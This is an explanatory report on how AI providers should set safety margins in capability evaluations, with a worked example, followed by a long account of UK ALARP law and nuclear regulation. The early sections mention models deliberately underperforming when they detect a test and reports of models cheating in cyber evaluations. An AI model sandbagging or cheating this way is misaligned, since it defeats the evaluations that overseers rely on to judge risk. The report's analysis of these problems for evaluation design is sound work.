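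*SWE-Bench Pro V2 (2026)* ran three models on 642 programming tasks under three scaffolds and found that the scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded. If about half the runs succeed, a scaffold's success rate typically differs from the average by less than three percentage points. Similarly, in the cyber tests of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains (2026)*, removing some tools lowered scores only slightly, because the models found simple ways to do without them.

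These results are compatible, because switching a model from one decent set of tools to another may change little, at least in programming, while testing with a poor set can miss most of what the model can do. Since the Code already requires thorough elicitation, the margin should only need to cover what good testers miss. A provider that wants a margin of three points instead of 28 should be able to show that it tried several scaffolds and large budgets and that the score had stopped rising.

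A model may also do badly on purpose. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects a test and underperforms, and testers must minimise this risk. AISI treats this as one of the abilities a model would need to evade human control, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of whether models can do it. Such a finding is hard to turn into an allowance. Ordinary measurement error is about as likely to be high as low and shrinks with more runs, but a model that deliberately fails a dangerous task will fail it in every run, so more repetitions would only make the wrong score look more reliable.

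Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in its cyber evaluations. A provider should remove the successes that came from cheating before it calculates the score. It should not rely on them to offset under-elicitation, because the two errors are unrelated and may affect different tasks.

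A safety margin on a test score is useful only if the test measures the relevant risk. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes safety tests as still under development and in need of standardisation. A provider could keep its model's score on a biology quiz 20 points below a risk tier and still learn little about whether the model can help somebody in a laboratory.

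### Safeguards that weaken

The third part of the margin covers safeguards that people get around or switch off, or that the model subverts. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. It also reports progress. For some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

Making an attack take forty times as much effort reduces the risk, but not by a factor of forty. If an attack used to take 10 hours and now takes 400, most casual misusers will give up, but a funded group can still carry it out. And once somebody has published a method, the next person may need almost no effort.

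Alder estimated the yearly chance of a very damaging cyberattack at up to 4% without safeguards and up to 0.4% with them, against a limit of 0.5%. Suppose a published bypass returns the risk to 4% until Alder repairs the safeguards, and that Alder's 0.4% estimate did not already allow for this. If the safeguards are down for ten days, the average risk over the year is almost exactly 0.5%. If they are down for a month, it is about 0.7%, which is over Alder's limit.

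The seemingly comfortable margin between 0.4% and 0.5% therefore amounts to ten days of repair time. This is close to what nuclear engineers call a cliff edge. Measure 4.1 does not specifically require providers to look for cliff edges, but the Code does require them to consider how likely the safeguards' effectiveness is to change when they test them, and to test in more depth where the acceptance decision depends on the safeguards. Alder could increase its margin by adding a safeguard that does not fail along with the others, or by preparing to withdraw the dangerous functions within hours.

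### A worked example

Suppose Alder also tests its model's knowledge of biological weapons on a scale of 0 to 100, and its tier begins at 60. The model scores 45. Alder thinks that better elicitation might add 8 points and that the model might gain 5 more before the next assessment in six months. The total would then be 58, which is below the tier. But the test also has a measurement error of 4 points, which raises the total to 62, so Alder must treat the tier as reached and apply the safeguards that its Framework prescribes.

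Nothing about the model has changed. The table shows how other choices would affect the result.

| Alder's choice | Elicitation | Growth | Measurement error | Adjusted score | Below the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out measurement error | 8 | 5 | 0 | 58 | Yes |
| Include it | 8 | 5 | 4 | 62 | No |
| Reassess after three months | 8 | 2.5 | 4 | 59.5 | Yes |
| Assume good testers missed little | 3 | 5 | 4 | 57 | Yes |
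| Use the largest gap Starace found | 28 | 5 | 4 | 82 | No |

Reassessing after three months justifies a smaller margin because the model has less time to improve. Lowering the elicitation allowance to 3 is also reasonable if Alder has evidence that its tests were thorough. The 28 points come from a different kind of test, so it would be odd to copy them without further argument. Alder has no similar justification for leaving out a known measurement error.

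Alder can also change the result by combining the allowances differently. Adding them assumes that everything goes wrong at once. For independent random errors, engineers often take the square root of the sum of the squares instead, which here gives about 10 points and a score of 55. But that method suits errors that can fall on either side of the true value, whereas better elicitation and further growth both push the score up. If 8 and 5 are Alder's best guesses, then 58 is its forecast for the model and contains no margin. If they are worst cases, adding them may count the same improvement twice, since both could include the gain from a new software tool.

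Alder could also leave every allowance unchanged and start the tier at 65. The model would then pass at 62, and the Model Report would show the same 17-point margin. Readers can therefore learn little about safety from a margin unless they also know why the tier starts where it does. This sum leaves out safeguards, because their weakness is expressed as a probability of harm rather than as points on a biology test, so Alder needs a separate allowance for them.

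### How providers have expressed margins

One approach is to set a warning threshold below the tier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)*, from Google DeepMind, describes tests designed to show when a system is approaching a dangerous level of capability. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful? (2025)* likewise recommends testing at the critical level and within a margin of it. It also recommends that evaluators agree on the threshold when they design the test, rather than debating it once they have the results. In Alder's case, the question of whether to count measurement error would then have been settled before anybody knew that the answer mattered.

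Other buffers have been set in computing power or time. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of further training. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. These intervals are easy to check, but they only work as margins if the provider also knows how much more dangerous a model could become between tests.

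Companies have also applied safeguards before they were sure that a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution against biological risk with its ChatGPT agent that July. This approach does not require choosing a margin in points, because doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards, but it depends on how much doubt the company is willing to admit.

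Not all of these buffers are standing rules. The precautionary decisions concerned particular models, and both companies have since replaced their 2024 documents, so the intervals in those documents are examples of how a company can write a buffer rather than current commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the Frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The Code requires a changelog, which should at least make it easier for the AI Office to see when a provider drops a buffer.

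### Can anybody check the margin?

A margin without a unit is hard to check. If a provider describes a risk as "moderate" and its limit as "high", nobody can say how far apart they are or whether an allowance for weak elicitation would bring the risk up to the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, and every company they examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* proposes a useful test: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

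The provider must detail its margins in the Model Report, where the AI Office can challenge them. This check is very useful if the provider itemises the margins. Had Alder reported 8 points for elicitation, 5 for growth and nothing for measurement error, an official could have quickly spotted the omission. The AI Office could also ask for more samples of the test results, compare Alder's allowances with those of its competitors, and check after six months whether the model had gained the 5 points allowed for growth. After a few such reports, the AI Office could see from Alder's record whether its allowances tend to be too small.

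But the Code does not say that the details must include numbers, so a provider could write a page about its cautious approach without giving the AI Office any figures to recalculate. Outsiders may see even less, because providers publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where necessary. Any challenge from the AI Office may also come only after the model is released.

Disclosure therefore lets officials criticise a margin but not establish that it is large enough. An official can object that 5 points for growth is less than the recent trend, but has no rule for deciding whether the margin should cover the likely error, the error in nineteen cases out of twenty, or the worst error anybody can imagine. Researchers have not yet settled the question either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a notable lack of stable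 scientific consensus in the field.

Without waiting for that consensus, the AI Office could ask providers to state each allowance in the same unit as the tier, explain how they combined the allowances, and show which changes in the assumptions would reverse the result. In its draft, ONR already expects nuclear operators to do the last of these, which is called a sensitivity study. The AI Office could also set minimum allowances in its guidance, as the toxicologists did with their factor of 100, and let a provider use smaller ones only if test results justified them.

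## How do tolerability limits and the ALARP test work?

The UK limits on risk are regulatory policy and date from 1988. The duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is law, and it applies even when the risk is below those limits. The test for ALARP comes from a court case about a coal mine.

### Edwards and gross disproportion

A miner named Edwards died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed in a Welsh colliery. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make their roadways secure but excused them if doing so was not reasonably practicable, and the Board argued that propping up all its roadways would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board in 1949.

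Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, the owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the risk and this sacrifice, with the risk insignificant by comparison. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, quotes the test in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Suppose props cost £1,200 and the risk they remove is worth £1,000. The props would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but under *Edwards* the owner has to install them because £1,200 is not grossly more than £1,000.

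The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 does not define "reasonably practicable". Under section 40, once the prosecution has shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Putting the burden of proof on the accused is unusual in criminal law, but the employer is the one who knows the plant, the options and what they cost. In *R v Chargot*, a House of Lords case that SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* discusses, Lord Hope said that the Act's purpose was not to impose wholly unreasonable burdens. The Act is aimed at material risks that any reasonable person would notice and guard against.

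The European Commission thought the British test was too lenient. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work, but lets member states limit employers' responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances and for exceptional events. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), the Commission argued that British law added another excuse by letting employers plead cost. The Court of Justice dismissed the action in June 2007. It held that the directive does not require liability without fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short of the protection the directive requires. The UK's victory was narrow, because the Court did not rule that cost is always a proper excuse.

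### Where the limits came from

The *Edwards* test sets no upper limit on risk. The system's upper limit grew out of the planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that experts, Parliament and the public could debate them. Until then, regulators had largely treated such figures as a matter for experts.

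HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It revised the document in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry, this one into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to all the industries HSE regulated.

HSE chose the word "tolerable" with care. People tolerate a risk when they put up with it for the sake of a benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced further if possible. If a risk is acceptable, they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE's framework divides risks into three regions, according to a person's chance of being killed in a year:

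- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity going.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000. The activity may go ahead if the risk is ALARP.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in 1,000,000 for workers and public alike. The regulator will not usually press for more, although the legal duty continues.

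Outright bans are rare, but regulations in 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, because nobody could be confident of controlling workers' exposure to it.

### Why these figures?

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks that British workers already accepted. It found that an annual risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. A company with 1,000 employees all at this limit would average one death a year.

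HSE thought the limit should clearly be at least ten times lower for the public, on whom others impose the risk. The resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 was also roughly the average chance of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE kept its own figure as the general limit and adopted his only as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations.

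A 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death a year does not change how people behave. It is about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, and far smaller than the risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

Limits on individual risk do not cover accidents that kill many people at once. A chemical works could expose each of its neighbours to a risk of only 1 in 100,000 a year and still be able to kill hundreds of them in one explosion. HSE therefore regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to large industrial installations. HSE calculated that safety improvements there had cut the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year.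 Parliament discussed HSE's reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

Regulators can extend the criterion to accidents of other sizes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document on major chemical sites, assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills 500 or more would then have to be ten times rarer than one that kills 50 or more, at 1 in 50,000 a year.

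Most of these grounds show that people have put up with a risk, which is weaker than showing that they agreed to it or should have. Some workers in dangerous trades may have had little choice of job, and the Canvey criterion rests on one political judgement about installations that already existed. HSE presents the figures as guidelines to be used with common sense, and warns that the Canvey criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

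The limits are also loose. In 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. HSE acknowledged that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". For most companies, the pressure to reduce risk therefore comes from the ALARP duty.

The limits are harder to evade because HSE applies them to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as somebody who works beside it for forty hours a week. Otherwise a company could replace its workers every few months and claim that each ran only a small risk, even though just as many people died.

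ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for the nuclear regulator's inspectors, treats the tolerability limits and the ALARP duty as separate tests, so even a broadly acceptable risk may not yet be ALARP.

### Good practice first

Companies seldom have to work out from scratch what is reasonably practicable. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with relevant good practice, the standards of control that the regulator recognises as meeting the law in that situation. If good practice is to fit a guard over a machine's moving parts, the owner must fit one and cannot argue that it is too expensive for a machine used only ten minutes a week. HSE assumes that cost and risk were properly balanced when the standard was adopted, so nobody needs to weigh them again for each machine.

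Approved Codes of Practice carry the most weight, because the 1974 Act gives them a special status in court. Regulators' guidance comes next, followed by other written standards, such as those from industry and professional bodies, and then by well-established unwritten practice. In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases*, HSE distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum, so a few companies that exceed the minimum do not raise it for everyone else. But good practice can become stricter as knowledge and technology improve, and companies must keep up. The owner of an old plant may be able to show that rebuilding it to modern standards would be grossly disproportionate, but must still consider partial improvements.

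A company may use a method other than relevant good practice if that method is at least as effective. ONR points out that no statute mentions relevant good practice, so a company has no legal duty to follow it as long as the risk is ALARP. In court, though, the regulator's view of good practice is likely to be persuasive.

Good practice may not fully cover a new technology or an unusual combination of hazards. The company then applies what good practice there is and asks two further questions, in HSE's words "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" Common sense is often enough to answer them. HSE considers it obviously disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, but obviously proportionate to spend the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

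Cost-benefit analysis is for the harder cases in between. HSE does not allow it to be the only argument that a risk is ALARP, or to be used to undermine existing standards and good practice.

### Working the sum

A cost-benefit analysis expresses costs and benefits in money. The cost of a safety measure includes buying, installing and maintaining it, and any production lost as a direct result. The company must subtract any savings the measure brings, such as less damage to equipment, and may not count the price of a luxury version where a standard one would do. It also may not take into account whether it can afford the measure. The benefit is the value of the deaths and injuries averted, plus savings such as not having to evacuate the neighbours.

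The company then divides the cost by the benefit. It may reject the measure if the result is greater than the "disproportion factor", according to HSE's draft checklist, which UKOPA, an association of pipeline operators, reproduced in *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004).

No court has fixed this factor and HSE has no formula for it, but there are rules of thumb. At the Sizewell B inquiry, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance on major hazards, likewise uses a factor that starts at 1 or 2 for risks close to broadly acceptable and rises to at least 10 at the limit of tolerability. The sliding scale is based on *Edwards*, where the court held that cost counts for less as the risk gets greater, in a passage quoted in UKOPA's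 *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020).

Suppose 100 workers each have a 2 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by a particular machine. This risk is a fifth of the limit for workers, so it is tolerable if it is ALARP. A safety device that lasts 20 years would reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000.

- Deaths averted: 100 workers × 20 years × 1/10,000 = 0.2
- Value of the benefit, at £2 million a death: 0.2 × £2 million = £400,000
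- Most the company must spend, with a factor of 3: £400,000 × 3 = £1.2 million

The company must install the device if it costs £1 million but may refuse if it costs £5 million. The device would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis at either price.

The £2 million is a round figure. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, taken from the appraisal of road safety schemes, and about £1.65 million in 2008. The official value rises with prices and incomes, so the table includes a higher value. It also includes other changes to the assumptions.

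| Assumption | Benefit | Device costing £1 million | Device costing £5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum | £400,000 | 2.5 times the benefit: required | 12.5 times: not required |
| A death valued at £2.5 million | £500,000 | 2 times: required | 10 times: not required |
| Future benefits discounted | £343,000 | 2.9 times: required | 14.6 times: not required |
| Risk five times higher | £2 million | 0.5 times: required | 2.5 times: required |
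| Risk five times lower | £80,000 | 12.5 times: not required | 62.5 times: not required |

Discounting gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. The Treasury's standard discount rate is 3.5% a year, but HSE in effect uses 1.5% for health and safety benefits, because people value safety more as they become richer. At 1.5%, £20,000 of benefit a year for 20 years is worth about £343,000 today, and the £1 million device is only just required.

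The last two rows matter most. HSE warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and here a fivefold error is enough to reverse either answer. The choice of disproportion factor also matters, since with a factor of 2 the company could refuse the £1 million device in the original calculation. The decision to reject the £5 million device is more secure, because even a factor of 10 would require the company to spend at most £4 million.

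### Cost arguments for removing protection

Suppose the company installs the device for £1 million and then finds that maintaining it costs another £100,000 a year. The protection is worth only £20,000 a year, so the managers propose to switch the device off. Safety engineers call this argument "reverse ALARP". The regulator, HSE, rejects this reasoning. It reads the law as forbidding companies to choose a less protective option merely because it is much cheaper. It expects companies to relax a precaution only in exceptional cases, for example when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or when far fewer people are exposed to it.

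Likewise, ONR expects a company choosing a design to start with the safest option and justify choosing anything less safe. If the company started with the cheapest option and costed each improvement separately, it might never seriously consider the safest one.

The rule against reverse ALARP has an awkward result. If the company had known the maintenance costs in advance, it could have refused to buy the device, because the total cost of £3 million would have been 7.5 times the benefit. A neighbouring plant that made the calculation once those costs were known could therefore lawfully operate without a device that this one has to keep. A company might also hesitate to try a precaution that it could never withdraw.

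HSE partly addresses this concern in *ALARP "at a glance"*, which allows a company to give up a stricter standard it had set itself, provided it still meets one accepted as ALARP. Cases without an accepted standard are harder. The ban has a good justification there, because without it a company could reopen the argument over every safeguard each time its budget was cut.

### Objections to the test

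The Act does not define the test, and SHP notes that there is little clear case law on what it requires, so nobody can look up whether £1.5 million would be a grossly disproportionate price for the device. The government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to review nuclear rules. In its interim report, the Taskforce (2025) said that many in the industry wanted the words "reasonably practicable" clarified, and it found that the current interpretation fostered risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions. The final *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found that ALARP sometimes requires ever lower risks even when the benefit is negligible or the cost disproportionate.

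HSE's list of "fallacies" about ALARP includes the belief that it means continually raising standards. If a better safeguard comes onto the market, a company has to adopt it only if the cost is not grossly disproportionate. HSE is right about the law, but this does not fully answer the complaint about practice, because a company that would have to prove its innocence in court has good reason to spend more than the law requires.

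The government published its response, *Building our nuclear nation*, in March 2026. According to Reed Smith's *UK Government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. A fixed factor would settle the argument over the £1.5 million device if everybody agreed on the risk, but it would not make the risk estimate more certain. A goal-setting law also has to be somewhat vague, because it must cover machines that have not been invented yet.

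Other critics object to putting a price on life. HSE replies that its figure reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the value of any particular person. At £2 million a death, an average person would pay £20 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people would together pay £2 million to avert one expected death. HSE has used a figure twice as high for deaths from cancer, because people are willing to pay more to avoid them. A company that rejects a precaution as too expensive has implicitly put a price on safety, and an explicit figure at least allows others to challenge it.

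A more troubling version of the objection is that the company keeps the money while its workers bear the risk. The sum alone does not address this, because it adds everybody's gains and losses together. The limit for individuals partly addresses it, since normally no saving can justify exposing a worker to a risk of more than 1 in 1,000. The disproportion factor also helps, because it makes the company pay more for safety than the sum alone would justify.

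The sum can look more exact than it is, as the last two rows of the table show, so regulators expect a sensitivity study here too. When the uncertainty is large, HSE wants companies to adopt any measure that seems reasonable on its face, so doubt about the figures favours taking the precaution. In the example, the company could not refuse the £5 million device just because it had a low estimate of the risk. It would have to show that the estimate was reliable enough to rule the device out.

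The sum also leaves out the wider benefits of the activity. Society considers these when it decides which risks to tolerate, but a company cannot count them when it decides whether a precaution is worth its cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce gives the example of a reactor at Hinkley Point C, which could avoid up to 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Regulators cannot take this into account in individual decisions, even if a costly precaution delays the reactor. Similarly, HSE says a railway operator need not consider whether higher fares would drive passengers onto more dangerous roads, because it cannot control or reliably predict their choices. HSE regards such questions as matters for the government. This division of work is sensible, but it means that decisions that each make one site safer could together make the country less safe.

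The ALARP test depends heavily on the company's own analysis, and the company saves money if it concludes that no further measures are needed. It might overstate the cost of a measure or leave out an option it does not want to pay for. One safeguard is that the company bears the burden of proof. Another is that it must at least follow good practice, whatever its own figures show. HSE has also commissioned databases of safety measures and their costs, so that its assessors can suggest options that a chemical company has left out.

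These checks work only if the inspectors know the technology well. Under HSE's guidance on major hazards, a risk counts as ALARP if neither the company nor the inspectors can identify a further measure that looks reasonable. An inspector who knows much less than the company may therefore accept a risk as ALARP because nobody has mentioned a precaution that would reduce it.

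## How do the UK nuclear and offshore regulators apply the test?

Nuclear operators and offshore oil and gas companies must submit their ALARP arguments to specialist inspectors and may not start work until the regulator agrees. The regulator is ONR for nuclear sites and mainly HSE for offshore work.

### Licences and permissions on nuclear sites

A company needs a site licence from ONR before it may install or operate a reactor in Great Britain. ONR first examines the company's management and safety culture and the suitability of the site, but does not ask for a full safety case at this stage. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), an advantage of early licensing is that the licence conditions give inspectors control while the design can still change.

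Every licence carries 36 conditions. Condition 14 requires the company to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, and Condition 23 requires it to use those cases to set the plant's operating limits, such as a maximum temperature. Breaking a condition is a crime punishable by an unlimited fine or a prison sentence.

The company then needs ONR's permission at later points, typically including the start of nuclear construction, the first loading of fuel, and the restart of a reactor after a long inspection shutdown. Some of ONR's powers to require permission come directly from the licence conditions. Others come from the company's own procedures, which have to sort proposed changes by how much harm a badly designed change could do. The company's engineers can approve the replacement of a pump with an identical one, but the procedures would normally also require ONR's agreement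 for a change whose design, if wrong, could lead to a serious release of radioactivity.

Because plants age and standards rise after permission is granted, Condition 15 requires periodic safety reviews, in which the company compares the plant with modern standards and looks at least ten years ahead. ONR accepts that an old plant may be ALARP at a higher risk than a new one, since it is usually harder to rebuild a plant than to design it well from the start. If a company argues against an improvement largely on the grounds that the plant will soon close, ONR accepts the argument only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, and normally rejects it even then if the risk is in the unacceptable region.

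### The numerical targets

ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain nine numerical targets. Each target has a Basic Safety Level, the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk, and a Basic Safety Objective, the boundary between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk. The table gives four of the nine targets, from the 2014 edition. A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures.

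| Target | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective | Is the Level law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv | Yes |
| Yearly dose to a person off the site | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv | Yes |
| Yearly chance that accidents at the site kill a particular person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | No |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | No |

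The two legal limits come from the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017. All the other figures, including every Objective, are ONR's policy. A company that misses one of these policy figures has not automatically broken the law, although ONR treats failure to meet a Level as a strong sign that the risk is not ALARP.

The last target includes deaths from cancer years later. It is also stricter than HSE's general criterion for large accidents, which is 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as HSE assumed for chemical sites, that criterion becomes 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths, which is ten times ONR's Level.

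No operator can confirm such figures from experience. Britain has run reactors for more than 1,500 reactor-years without an accident on this scale, but that record rules out only rates above about 1 in 500 a year, with 95% confidence. Engineers therefore estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, a method called probabilistic safety analysis. Suppose a reactor loses its grid connection once in ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and a separate emergency system also fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three happen together once in 10 million years. But if a flood that comes once in 100,000 years would disable everything at once, the true risk is about a hundred times higher. This is why ONR wants the analysis to expose weaknesses in the plant as well as produce a figure below the target.

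ONR does not use this framework for decisions about security. A thief or saboteur plans and adapts to the defences, so ONR does not think numerical estimates suit the threat. It bases these decisions on the state's assessment of the threat, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, and how much harm an attack could do.

### What happens above and below the targets

An operator that has reached a Basic Safety Objective must still reduce the risk further if this is reasonably practicable. Inspectors use the Objective only to decide when to stop pressing for more. They will check that the operator's figures are sound and then turn to plants with higher risks. If the operator knows of a £500 change to a procedure that would make the plant noticeably safer, the law requires it to make the change even though no inspector is likely to ask. The operator may stop short of the Objective if further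 improvements would cost grossly more than they are worth.

When a plant exceeds a Basic Safety Level, ONR considers shutting it or restricting what it does. This is not always possible, because an old store full of radioactive waste cannot be shut down like a reactor and remains dangerous even if nobody works there. If the Level is not a legal limit, ONR will allow operation to continue where no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce it later.

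ONR also separates the operator's legal duty from its own decision on permission. It first assesses whether the risk is ALARP, considering only what the operator controls. If it is not, ONR can still give permission when the shortfall is small, or when refusing would raise the risk somewhere else. For example, delaying a new waste store might keep waste in a deteriorating old one for longer. Operators sometimes include such arguments in the safety case itself, under names such as "holistic ALARP", and ONR asks them to set these out separately. This separation lets ONR allow a plant to operate without claiming that it meets the standard.

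### A reactor design under assessment

Before a company applies to build a new type of reactor, it can ask ONR to assess the design through a voluntary process called Generic Design Assessment. ONR expects the company to show that the design follows relevant good practice, explain how it improves on earlier versions, and conclude that no reasonably practicable improvement remains. ONR accepted Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor design through this process in December 2017.

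The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, whose 2025 review criticised how the sector applies ALARP, describes two episodes from that assessment. One concerned the used fuel pool, which in this type of reactor sits high in the building, on the operating deck. Heavy loads therefore have to be raised and lowered a long way, and one could be dropped. Hitachi-GE argued that the layout was standard for boiling water reactors and that experience abroad showed it to be ALARP. Some inspectors disagreed, citing the 30 cm limit on lifting height at Sizewell B as relevant good practice. The alternatives included a second lifting system, major changes to the building, and a ramp needing a 230-metre structure. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the company had spent a lot of time and money on the dispute.

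The inspectors were right to ask what more the company could do, because ALARP requires that question. But Sizewell B is a different type of reactor, so its lifting limit was weak evidence of good practice for this one. The Taskforce considers the alternatives grossly disproportionate and says some would have increased the risk. It does not give their costs or estimate the danger from a dropped load, so readers cannot check whether the alternatives were disproportionate.

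In the second episode, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. The Taskforce puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, or 0.0001 mSv a year for a member of the public. This figure allows a rough ALARP calculation. Regulators assume that radiation causes fatal cancer in proportion to the dose, at a rate of 5% per 1,000 mSv, so the filters would lower a person's risk by 1 in 200 million a year. Suppose 10,000 neighbours each received this benefit for 60 years.

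- Deaths averted: 10,000 people × 60 years × 1/200,000,000 = 0.003
- Value of the benefit, at £2 million a death: £6,000
- Most the company must spend, with a factor of 10: £60,000

Filters for two parts of a power station would almost certainly cost far more than £60,000, so on these figures the law did not require them. But the £60,000 covers only normal operation, and the filters would be worth more if they would also trap radioactive material after an accident with the fuel.

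The Taskforce cites the filters as an example of companies adding equipment to satisfy a regulator instead of defending a position they believe is ALARP. Arguing can cost more than adding the equipment, particularly when delay is expensive. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new facility.

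### What the 2025 review wanted to change

The Taskforce found that companies treat the Basic Safety Objectives as requirements, whatever their legal status, and that relevant good practice tends to become stricter even when risk has not increased, because the safety case for the latest plant becomes the starting point for the next one. Most ALARP arguments in the sector are qualitative. Companies often estimate how much a measure would reduce the risk but seldom compare that reduction with the measure's cost, which makes it hard for them to show that an inspector is asking for too much.

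The Taskforce's main numerical example is the Objective of 0.02 mSv a year for people living near a site. This figure is derived from HSE's level for a broadly acceptable risk, 1 in 1,000,000 a year, and an assumed risk of 5% per 1,000 mSv. It is less than a hundredth of the dose people receive from other sources. HSE, which regulated nuclear sites at the time, lowered some of the dose Objectives in 2006. The Taskforce points out that HSE did so because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because of new evidence that radiation was more harmful.

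The point about 2006 is strong, because companies' voluntary improvements should not raise the standard for everybody else. The comparison with background radiation is weaker, because nobody can do much about most natural radiation and HSE applies the figure of 1 in 1,000,000 to other industries too. A higher Objective for nuclear sites would mean either treating their neighbours differently from those of a chemical works or rejecting the assumption about low doses, which the Taskforce does not propose.

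Two of the recommendations would change the ALARP test considerably. The Taskforce wanted the government to direct ONR to treat a broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. It also wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, arguing that the courts have been inconsistent. Much of this argument rests on a remark by a Supreme Court judge in *Baker v Quantum* (2011). The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* quotes the judge as calling gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether the remark is binding.

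In the previous section's example, the company had to install a safety device that cost £1 million and was worth £400,000, because the disproportion factor was 3. Under a test of simple proportionality, the company could argue that it need not install the device. The Taskforce's list of relevant factors also includes whether a measure might prevent "a desirable activity", so a company could for the first time count the benefits of its own power station when deciding how safe to make it.

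### The replies and what has changed since

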